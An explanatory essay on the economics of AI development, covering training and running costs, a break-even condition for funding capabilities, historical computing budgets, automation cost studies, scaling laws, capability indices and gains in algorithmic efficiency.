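# How Investment Determines Which AI Capabilities Get Built

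## What an AI capability costs and when someone will pay for it

An AI capability is a task that an AI system can do well enough to be useful, such as transcribing speech, finding faults in photographs of machine parts or writing a working computer program. Researchers often know roughly how to build a capability years before anyone does, because the work costs money and someone has to expect a return on it. Economists and forecasters who study AI investment therefore treat money as one of the causes of technical progress. The amount of money available and the return investors expect influence which capabilities companies build and in what order.

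Most current AI systems are built on a model, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train a model by having a computer work through a lot of data, compare the model's output with the desired one, and adjust the numbers slightly each time to reduce the error. A training run is one complete round of this process. Inference is running the finished model to do a task. Training and inference both use compute, which means both the calculation and the specialised chips that perform it. Engineers measure calculation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single basic arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication.

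Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces of about three quarters of a word. In a simple design, each number in the model is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model of 100 billion numbers needs about 200 billion arithmetic operations (FLOP) per token. Training needs about three times as much per token, because the computer must also work backwards through the model to find how each number contributed to the error. Training this model on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about sixty billion times the 10¹⁴ FLOP it would take to write a 500-token answer.

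An AI capability has a building cost and a running cost. The developer pays the building cost once, before there is anything to sell, and it stays the same whether one person or a billion people use the result. The running cost is small, but it recurs with every use.

### What goes into the building cost

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated what developers had spent on frontier models released up to the end of 2023. They counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it was released. Chips were the largest cost. Because a developer still owns its chips when a run ends, the researchers charged each run only for the value the chips lost during it. They assumed, from the past rate of improvement in hardware, that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year. On their formula, a $30,000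 chip used for 90 days adds about $2,400 to the cost of a run.

For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, this method gives about $40 million for the final training run, including electricity. Buying the hardware outright cost an estimated $800 million, which is the better guide to how much capital a newcomer would have had to raise before starting. The $40 million figure is more useful for judging whether the run was worth its cost. Estimates based on cloud rental prices averaged about twice those from the first method, probably because large developers own their chips or negotiate private terms.

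On average, AI chips made up 44% of the cost of a final training run, the rest of the servers 29%, and the network connecting the servers 17%. Energy was only 9%, but a developer can still struggle to find a site with enough power.

The final training run follows many experiments, failed attempts and tests. From scattered evidence about a few models, Cottier and colleagues estimate that development as a whole takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. They put the hardware cost of the whole GPT-4 project at about $90 million. They then added the cost of research staff for four models: GPT-3 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, OPT-175B from Meta and Gemini Ultra from Google. Counting pay in shares, staff made up 29–49% of the total, computing hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%. The staff figures are rough because the researchers started from the number of contributors each developer listed (25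 for GPT-3, 284 for GPT-4) and had to guess how much of their time these people gave. The totals are probably too low, since they leave out data-centre buildings and the purchase of training data. Costs have also risen a great deal since then; the paper found growth of 2.4 times a year.

Company accounts provide more recent evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, broke down the 2025 spending of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and compared it with that of two Chinese developers that had published accounts for part of that year.

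| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff and other | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

All three companies spent more on compute for research than on compute for customers, and the two smaller ones did so by a much wider margin. Epoch AI inferred the figures in the Anthropic column from press reports. It added a projected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue of $4.5 billion to get total expenses, and took a reported gross margin of 40% to mean that serving customers cost the other 60% of revenue.

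Anthropic disclosed its own figures in the prospectus for its autumn 2026 share sale. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. Epoch's two compute lines come close, at a total of $6.8 billion, but its figure for everything else was far too low, at $2.9 billion against $5.3 billion. Accounting may explain some of the difference, since Epoch started from a measure of loss that excludes depreciation.

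Research has taken a growing share since then. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the prospectus that serving customers accounted for at most 27% of that, down from at most 44% a year earlier. These shares are estimates, because Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and does not publish the split. They also don't show what any single capability cost, since research spending covers several models, experiments that led nowhere and the staff's own use of Claude.

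The token is the natural unit for running costs, since many customers pay per token, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explained. In November 2026 the model Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Sacra's investor profile *Anthropic*. A job in which the model reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 would cost the customer $1.20. Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, so the job would cost it about 18 cents. Token prices fall quickly. An agent that rereads its files many times can use far more tokens than the length of its answer suggests.

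### The condition for building

A simple inequality brings the two costs together. An investor who cares only about money will pay for a capability when

p(v − c)N > F

Here F is the cost of building the capability, p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and N is the number of times people will use the capability. Each use has a value v and a running cost c, so if the attempt succeeds, each use leaves a margin of v − c. If it fails, the investor has lost F and has nothing to sell.

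Suppose a capability costs $500 million to build, has an even chance of working and would earn a margin of $10 per use. The expected margin is then $5 per use, so the project needs 100 million uses to break even. With a margin of $1, it would need a billion. With a margin of $10,000, which is conceivable for a step in designing a drug, it would need only 100,000. If each use costs more to provide (c) than it is worth (v), no number of uses will make the project profitable, however cheap the capability was to build.

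The value v includes only the part of the benefit that reaches whoever pays F. A capability may be worth $100 to each user and still attract no investor if rivals can copy it and drive the price down to the running cost. One training run produces a model that can do thousands of different things, so once a company has paid for the general model, F for one further skill is only the cost of the additional data, compute and staff time.

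Timing also matters because the money is spent before the income arrives. If the 100 million uses in the example are spread evenly over five years and investors require a return of 15% a year, the expected income of $500 million is worth only about $335 million at the start. The project then needs about 149 million uses to break even, instead of 100 million. A rise in the return investors require can therefore stop a project even when the technology has not changed.

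The inequality also leaves out several motives for paying. Governments fund military and intelligence systems that nobody will sell on a per-use basis. A company may build a capability at a loss to keep customers who would otherwise leave for a rival that has it, and its gain is the revenue it keeps. Prestige is also a motive for some projects.

Another omission is the value of being able to stop partway. Take the same capability with only 80 million expected uses. Success would bring in $800 million, so at even odds the expected income is $400 million, and an investor who must commit the full $500 million should refuse. Suppose instead that the first $50 million pays for an experiment that settles whether the method works. Half the time it doesn't, and the investor stops there and loses $50 million. The other half of the time, the investor spends the remaining $450 million and takes in $800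 million. The expected result is a gain of $125 million, compared with a loss of $100 million when the investor must commit everything at the start. Real experiments rarely settle a question so completely, but the example helps explain why companies fund early work on capabilities that they would not yet pay to finish.

### Cheaper computers and smaller budgets, 1960–1990

Computers improved enormously between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs hardly benefited. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Power and Presence* (1998) that the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second), which he compared with the brainpower of an insect. Computing power per dollar rose steeply, but the money spent on each machine fell just as fast.

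In the mid-1960s, American defence funding gave AI researchers access to computers that cost $10 million. Budgets shrank after the Vietnam War, and researchers used $1 million machines instead. By the early 1980s they had $100,000 minicomputers, by the late 1980s $10,000 workstations, and in the 1990s many of them worked on personal computers that cost a few thousand dollars. The number of machines grew as their price fell, so the field had more computing power in total, but it was spread thinly over more people. Around 1990 the price of a machine could hardly drop further, and after that AI programs got the full benefit of better hardware. On Moravec's figures, personal computers reached 10 MIPS in 1993 and over 100 in 1997, and over those years programs began to read text and recognise speech with some success.

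Computer chess was an exception to this pattern. The best programs' ratings rose from about 800 in 1956, a beginner's level, to over 2,700 in 1997, a world champion's level. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov that year, had special chips that, by Moravec's estimate, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer. In *The big freeze* (1998), a caption in his book *Robot*, Moravec attributed the exception to prestige, which attracted money from large computer companies and talented machine designers. He named petroleum exploration and intelligence gathering as further exceptions because of their high return on investment. The evidence for these two is thin, and elsewhere he wrote only that such exceptions "probably exist". Chess programmers also often didn't have to buy the Cray and CDC supercomputers they used, because the machines were being tested before delivery to nuclear weapons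 laboratories.

Moravec also explained why the most powerful machines of his day would not be used for AI. He estimated the human brain's computing power at roughly 100 million MIPS, and experimental supercomputers that cost tens of millions of dollars each could already do a few million in 1998. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". The owners of such machines used them for physical simulations, which had no cheaper substitute.

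In the inequality, this is an argument about c. Moravec knew that developers could train a program once on a large computer and then copy it to any number of customers, and he described the speech recognition software of the time as being made this way. Copying spreads F over many uses but doesn't lower c, so a program that needs its own $20 million computer every time it runs is still too expensive if its work is worth one salary.

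In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued that if computing power set the pace of AI, as Moravec claimed, a funder could have sped up progress by dismissing most researchers and giving their machines to the rest. Moravec partly agreed. He estimated that giving the equipment of 99% of AI laboratories to the remaining 1% would have multiplied the power of each machine by 100, an advantage of about seven years, but said the political reaction would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that even then, by Moravec's own logic, the remaining laboratories would have been better off, and asked whether Moravec would endorse such a plan.

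Moravec replied with a small model of 1,000 researchers, each costing $100,000 a year and each with a computer that costs the same. The computers start at 100 MIPS, the price of computing power halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. At that rate, the researchers have enough computing power in year 20. If the funder dismisses seven eighths of them and spends the savings on machines, the date moves to year 17. With only ten researchers, each using a supercomputer that costs $10 million a year, it moves to year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. He also pointed out that even if they did, few applications would be worth $10 million a year, so most people would have to wait several more years to afford the result.

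Hanson found the model incomplete because it did not relate the number of successful experiments to the number of researchers and the power of their machines. He noted that without some penalty for hiring many people at once, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

He also had a more damaging objection. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, speech and handwriting recognition precisely because those fields seemed to depend on computing power. Most had chosen problems that they thought depended on how much a program knew, so he argued that progress in the first group proves little about the second. Moravec thought those researchers were mistaken, and later experience with large models has mostly supported him. But he also conceded that some of the field's founders had not wanted bigger computers,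 so lack of money was only part of the explanation. Another part was that expensive hardware could add little usable speed. Moravec never got more than about 40 MIPS out of a Connection Machine, a parallel computer, with 4,096 processors, while the workstation on his desk delivered 20.

His history is good evidence that cheaper computing reaches a field only if someone keeps paying for it, but weaker evidence that a lack of computing power was what held AI back in those thirty years.

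### Computer vision compared with wages

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tries to measure how often a feasible AI capability is worth its cost. It estimates which tasks American businesses would save money by automating with computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Earlier studies had mostly listed the tasks that AI might be able to do, without estimating what automating them would cost.

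The researchers searched a US government database of almost 20,000 work tasks and found 420 that computer vision could perform. They asked people who knew each job how accurate a worker had to be, then estimated the cost of a system that reached the same accuracy, covering engineers, training data, compute and maintenance over five years. They compared that cost with what firms of different sizes pay people for the task. A firm automates when it has enough of the work to bring the average cost of the system below the cost of labour. The researchers call this point the minimum viable scale.

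The study's example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients takes about 6% of a baker's time, so a camera system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year. In the main version of the model, engineers cost $1.765 million to set up a system and about $243,000 a year to maintain it. At those costs, a firm would need roughly 150 bakers to break even over five years, counting benefits as well as wages but excluding the cost of data. Running the system would add only about $48 a year per baker at the study's chip prices.

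Svanberg and colleagues estimated that businesses across the economy would find it worthwhile to automate vision tasks that account for 23% of the pay for all such tasks. About 36% of jobs included at least one task that computer vision could do, but only 8% included one that the employer would gain from automating. Changing any one cost within a plausible range raised the 23% share to 33% at most, and doubling the value of the system's work raised it to 30%. In an extreme case, with free data and compute and the setup cost cut to $165,000, the share reached only 49%, because so much of the work is spread across small firms and small parts of jobs.

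The setup cost is the weak point of the estimate. The researchers took it from a case study of a single project, which predicted time series and didn't involve images, and applied it to every task. They also considered only systems that completely replace a person at a task. General models that can already interpret images have since made the extreme case more realistic for many tasks, because a firm no longer has to train its own system. It still has to connect the model to its work and check the results.

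*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that a system must take over a whole task. In its model, each firm chooses how accurate a system to buy and leaves the remaining work to people. The study draws on a survey of 3,778 people with knowledge of the jobs and, like the earlier study, covers 420 vision tasks. For individual firms, work accounting for about 11% of the pay for these tasks was worth automating, and most of the saving came from systems that did part of a task. This is half the earlier share, even though firms in the new model have more choices. The two studies calculate costs differently, so the drop does not mean that automation became less attractive between 2024 and 2026. The difference does suggest that neither percentage is firm, and because the two teams share several members, the results still lack an independent check.

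Both studies agree on the effect of scale. When one supplier builds a system and sells it to every firm with the same task, N becomes the demand of the whole economy. Li and colleagues found that the share worth automating then rises sharply. The bakery shares the cost of the engineers with thousands of other bakeries, each paying a small part of it in the price of each use.

The newer study also explains why firms would often stop at partial automation. Each improvement in accuracy costs more than the last, and going from good to nearly perfect can cost many times more than all the earlier improvements combined. Paying for better accuracy benefits a firm only until the next improvement costs more than the labour it would save.

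## How extra spending turns into capability

A company that spends more on a training run mostly buys more compute. As compute grows, a model's average error falls predictably over a very wide range, and researchers call these patterns scaling laws. Developers can use them to estimate a large model's error before paying to train it, but investors can learn much less from them about what the model will be able to do.

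### What a scaling law measures

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, giving every possible token a probability. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text it did not see in training. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.30, and one that gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because nobody can know for certain how a writer will continue a sentence. Any loss beyond that is the reducible error, which a better model could remove.

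In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a given factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. A simple scaling law for compute looks like this:

L = E + A × C^(−a)

L is the loss, C is the training compute and E is the floor. A is a constant that sets the size of the reducible error, and the exponent a sets how fast that error shrinks as compute grows. If a is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. At that rate, halving the reducible error takes about a million times the compute. If a were 0.1, it would take only about a thousand times.

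Suppose a $10 million run leaves a reducible error of 0.50. At the same prices, a $100 million run would bring it down to 0.446 and a $1 billion run to 0.397. The first step costs an extra $90 million and lowers the error by 0.054, and the second costs an extra $900 million and lowers it by 0.049. Per dollar, the second step lowers the error about one eleventh as much as the first.

Developers fit the curve to a series of small, cheap models and extend it to the large one they are considering. Funders can therefore know some of a system's abilities before they decide whether to build it, as Lohn (2023) pointed out in *Scaling AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

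### The early laws and what has changed since

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used scaling laws for language models. They found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. Their formula had no floor below which the loss could not fall, so ten times the compute would cut the whole loss by about 11%. They advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that this advice wasted compute, and that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat much larger models trained on less text. Their formula includes a floor, and its constants imply an exponent of about 0.15 for the loss above it, so ten times the compute would remove about 30% of that part.

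Lohn estimates that a model with a trillion parameters would have cost about $25 million to train under the older rule and about $650 million under the Chinchilla rule, though the second model would be much more capable. Under the Chinchilla rule, model size and the amount of training text grow equally fast, so each grows with the square root of compute. The cost of running the model grows at the same rate, so a developer that spends 100 times as much on training gets a model that costs about ten times as much to use.

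That running cost soon gave developers a reason to depart from the Chinchilla rule also. The rule gives the cheapest way to train a model to a given loss but leaves out the cost of running it afterwards. A company that expects billions of uses can save money by training a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends. It can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation.

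Both laws also cover only the initial training on text. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded that improvements increasingly come from further training on particular kinds of task and from letting a model do more computation before it answers. It also found that more compute in initial training still helps. Researchers disagree about how quickly returns diminish in the later stages, which the exponents from 2020 and 2022 don't measure.

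### How much of the growth in compute is money

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, with a 90% interval of four to six times. Compute can grow because developers spend more or because each dollar buys more, and the two rates multiply. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and the price-performance of AI chips by a factor of 1.49. Multiplying these gives 5.2, close to the measured growth in compute.

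At these rates, spending doubles about 1.8 times a year and price-performance about 0.6 times, so spending accounts for roughly three of every four doublings in compute. The close match may be partly luck, since the chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020. Cottier and colleagues measured slower growth in costs, 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, compute would grow only 3.6 times a year, but spending would still account for more than two thirds of the doublings. Epoch AI found that training compute had grown 4.4 times a year since 2010 and again attributed most of the growth to spending.

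Price-performance also improves less steadily than the average suggests. In Epoch AI's data it rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The average is plausibly between 36% and 66% a year. It is calculated from each chip's theoretical maximum speed and purchase price, so it leaves out the cost of servers and networks and how well the software uses the chips.

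Developers turn the extra money into compute by using more chips and running them for longer. Epoch AI estimated that since 2018 the number of chips in a large training run has grown 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects runs of more than about nine months to be a poor use of money and projects that frontier runs will reach this limit around 2027. To keep compute growing at the same rate after that, developers would have to add chips faster.

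### From compute to broad capability

Loss is a poor way to compare models from different companies because the companies use different texts and different sets of tokens, so researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark is only useful for a while, because weak models all score near zero on it and, a few years later, strong models all score near 100%.

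Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. Their method assumes that

expected score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and s is the benchmark's steepness. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If s is 4, a model 0.55 units above that point should score 90%, and one 0.55 units below should score 10%. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

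The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this approach. Its scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary, but a rise of ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

The fit uses no information about compute, so a connection between compute and capability isn't built into it. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They measured the slope using three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share methods and data. On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units on their scale. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 was 0.84 units, or 20 ECI points, so ten times the compute adds about nine points.

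This exchange rate is very uncertain. In Epoch AI's scores from September 2026, the Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters scores 15 points higher than the one with 7 billion, and took about ten times the compute. The largest Llama 3.1 model took about 50 times the compute of the smallest but scores only 14 points higher, which is about eight points for each tenfold increase. Each model's score is uncertain by several points, and nobody has published a comparable family of frontier models to check the rate at today's scale.

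Progress at the frontier has also sped up. Epoch AI fitted a trend to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and found that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Among other models, the top score rose by six points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. If each tenfold increase in compute adds nine points, compute that grows fivefold a year would add about six points a year, less than half the recent pace. That matches the earlier trend, but probably by coincidence, because methods were also improving in those years.

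The rest of the recent gain has to come from better methods and from spending outside initial training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up in three of the four measures it examined: the length of task a model can complete, an index of mathematics tests, and the ECI. On these, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, WeirdML V2, tests whether a model can write working code in five attempts with no other tools. It showed no speed-up, but older models had only about a year of results on that test, so a change would have been hard to detect.

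Most of the tasks behind the three faster measures come from mathematics and programming. A computer can check answers in these fields, which makes it easy to train a model by scoring its attempts, and AI companies have concentrated on these fields. An extra dollar probably bought less improvement in work where a person has to judge the result. The 14-point figure is therefore a poor guide to progress across all kinds of work.

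A single number also hides differences between models with similar scores. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, while several scored lower than predicted on an image-understanding benchmark. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A highly specialised model can get a low ECI score despite being excellent at its task, and a developer can raise a model's score by training for the benchmarks. The index also leaves out speed and price, which matter to customers.

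A high ECI score does not guarantee useful work either. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own office, including the two with the highest scores, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met Epoch's standard for employees.

### The argument from diminishing returns

Lohn used a scaling law to estimate what very expensive models could do. The data came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. OpenAI had used smaller models to predict how well GPT-4 would write short programs. Lohn assumed that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, converted compute into dollars and extended the curve.

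| Training cost | Estimated share of attempts that succeed |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% |
| $100 million | 74% |
| $1 billion | about 80% |
| $1 trillion | about 91% |

Raising spending from $10 million to $100 million adds ten percentage points to the score on this programming test, while raising it from $1 billion to $1 trillion adds eleven, for about 11,000 times as much extra money. Yet when Lohn was writing, in late 2023, the best published result was already 94.4%, which its developers reached by adapting GPT-4 to the task without training a larger model. Lohn calculated that reaching that score through scale alone would have cost more than a quadrillion dollars.

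The comparison supports Lohn's point that ingenuity can beat money, but the figures are rough. The curve covers only 23 fairly easy problems, whereas the record probably covers the full test. GPT-4 scored 74% on those 23 problems and 67% on what was probably the full test. Extrapolating from $100 million to $1 trillion also goes ten thousand times beyond the largest model in the data. And ingenuity and scale are only partly alternatives, since the same adaptations would probably improve a larger model too.

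Lohn also thought that diminishing returns were already slowing investment. The gaps between OpenAI's first four GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. On Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA had 25 times as many downloads as the largest. Small models have remained popular where they are good enough, but the slowdown in frontier training did not last. Epoch AI, with data up to late 2026, still finds it growing fivefold a year. Developers evidently expected the smaller gains to be worth the higher cost, though they may have been wrong.

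### When a small gain is worth a large cost

One reason to keep spending is that a capability can become much more valuable once its reliability passes a certain level. Lohn raised this possibility but did not measure it. Suppose that each successful program is worth $100 to a customer after running costs, and each failure costs $300 to find and repair. The customer breaks even when 75% of attempts succeed. On Lohn's curve, the $100 million model succeeds 74% of the time, so the customer loses an average of $4 per attempt and the model isn't worth using. The $1 billion model succeeds 80% of the time, so the customer gains an average of $20 per attempt. After 50 million attempts, those gains would cover the model's training cost.

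Passing a threshold can justify one very large increase in spending without justifying every later one. In the same example, the trillion-dollar model would gain $64 per attempt, $44 more than the $1 billion model, so it would need about 23 billion attempts to repay the extra cost.

Small gains in accuracy are more valuable in tasks with many steps. If an agent has to get 100 steps right in a row and succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it will finish the job only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90% of the time. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step would turn an unreliable assistant into one that customers find useful.

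The time horizon, a measure published by the evaluation organisation METR, provides some evidence for this effect. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts. When the ECI was launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Ho and colleagues' formula implies that the 0.39 units that come with ten times the compute would make the time horizon about four times as long. If the profit on a task grew in proportion to its length, a developer that spent ten times as much on training would need only 2.5 times as many uses to break even. That is a much better return than the fall in loss suggests. But the formula describes models that differed in their methods as well as their compute, so it may not hold when only compute grows.

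Thresholds also differ between customers. One firm can use a model that is right 60% of the time because it checks every answer cheaply, while another needs 99.9%. If a company sells to many firms with different thresholds, total demand may rise smoothly even though each firm's decision is abrupt. Sharp jumps in revenue are more likely where many customers face the same legal or safety standard, or where one large buyer dominates the market.

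### Why falling error does not reveal which skills will appear

A developer can predict its next model's loss well and still not know whether the model will be able to do a particular task, partly because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a certain skill, and a new model goes from a loss of 3 on those tokens to predicting them perfectly. The average loss falls by only 0.0003. Tenfold spending lowered it by about 0.05 in the earlier example, so even a complete change in this skill would be too small to notice in the average.

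The way a test is marked can also make steady progress look sudden. Lohn gives the example of multiplication, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get an eight-digit answer right about 0.4% of the time. At 80% per digit, that rises to 17%, and at 95% it rises to 66%. Researchers who look only at complete answers would see almost nothing and then a rapid rise. They call such jumps emergent abilities. Lohn considers many of them a result of the marking, though the jump is real for a customer who needs the whole answer to be right.

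Early scores are also little help in predicting when a rise will come. When every model scores close to zero on a test, many different S-shaped curves fit the data about equally well. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

Lohn suggests breaking important tasks into simpler parts, each with its own scaling law, and using those laws to find the point at which the whole task becomes possible. This could work for jobs with a known sequence of steps, as long as failures at different steps are not closely linked. The method is harder to apply to tasks such as writing a best-selling novel, because people don't agree on what the steps are.

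A model's particular skills also depend on its developer's choices, not just on total compute. Two companies can spend the same amount on training and get models with similar overall scores, but one model may be better at programming and the other at reading images because the companies chose different data and tasks. A forecast for a single skill therefore needs to account for how much a developer will spend on that skill, as well as the total training budget.

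## How far better algorithms can replace money

A developer can improve a model by spending more or by finding a method that gets more out of the same compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of capability. If it rises quickly for everyone, a company with a small budget can soon build what only the largest companies could afford a few years earlier. But some of the most important methods seem to help large training runs far more than small ones, so developers still need money to get the full benefit.

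### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers can hold capability fixed and measure how far the compute needed to reach it falls. If a benchmark score took 9 × 10²³ FLOP last year and takes 3 × 10²³ this year, efficiency has tripled. Researchers can also hold compute fixed and measure the gain in capability. A developer that uses 9 × 10²³ FLOP again this year gets a model that would have taken 27 × 10²³ FLOP with last year's methods. The run's effective compute is therefore 27 × 10²³ FLOP, its physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. At about nine ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute, a tripling adds about four points.

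These two measurements agree only if the new method has the same advantage at every scale. Most published estimates assume that it does. They also attribute to efficiency any improvement that raw compute does not explain, including gains from better training data.

Anson Ho reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published the best-known estimate in 2024, in a history of language models since 2012. Three more followed in 2025: one from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, one from Scher, and one that Ho and colleagues derived from their common scale for benchmarks.

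| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 16 times | 2 to 200 |
| Anson Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The choice of estimate greatly changes the projected cost of training. If a capability costs $100 million to train today and chip prices stay constant, it will cost about $11 million in two years at the lowest rate in the table and $1 million at Ho's best guess.

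The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 2024 history covers only initial training on text. The later estimates include some of the gains from further training, and Ho's guess is meant to include all of them. The first reasoning models alone improved results on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have.

Another reason is a shortage of data. Many developers do not disclose their training compute, and few models are close enough in capability to compare directly. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would rise by a factor of 240 million in a year.

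Statistical models smooth out such oddities, but they also need assumptions. In one paper, Ho assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this is false, and that correcting for it could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times lower.

Some of the measured efficiency also comes from another developer's spending. A distilled model takes little compute to train, but researchers usually don't count the compute used to train the large model it learned from. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the training compute.

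Despite these problems, Ho thinks algorithmic efficiency is likely to be growing several-fold a year, because different ways of estimating it support that figure. That would make better algorithms about as important as money. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, investment by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by at least 3. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, and algorithms contribute more than investment. The report attributes the efficiency gains mostly to many small improvements, but experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggest a very different explanation.

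### Improvements that need scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the algorithmic gains to particular inventions. The 2024 history had estimated a total gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablations, experiments in which researchers replace one component of a model with an older version and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss.

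They used a very small transformer, with 3.6 million parameters. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the network design behind almost all current language models. Most of the later improvements turned out to be modest:

- A newer activation function, the formula that transforms signals inside the network, raised efficiency by 17%.
- A newer way of marking each token's position raised it by 44%.
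- Rescaling the signals before each processing step instead of after it raised it by 87%.
- The Adam optimiser, a rule for adjusting the model's numbers, also raised it by 87%.
- Better schedules for the size of those adjustments raised it by less than 5%.

Multiplying the separate results for four improvements predicted a 3.43-fold gain, but when the researchers reversed all four at once, the difference was only 1.33-fold. They suggest that an old part works less well in a new model than it did alongside the parts of its own time, so testing parts one by one exaggerates their value. Even after adding improvements from other studies, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain at this small scale, out of the 22,000-fold total.

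They then tested whether the gains grow with compute. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, at eight sizes each. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach the same loss. At about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it needed 26 times as much. The transformer's loss follows a steeper scaling law, so its lead widens as budgets grow. A power law through those two points gives

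gain ≈ 6.3 × (C / 10¹⁵)^0.42

where C is the compute used to train the transformer. At 10¹⁸ FLOP the gain would be about 115 times, and at 2 × 10²³ FLOP about 19,000 times.

This is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its advantage over the old method grows with the compute used. The four later changes to the transformer hardly altered the slope, so their benefit was about the same at every size the team tested. The researchers calculated that one other change was scale-dependent, the move from Kaplan's advice on model size to the Chinchilla rule.

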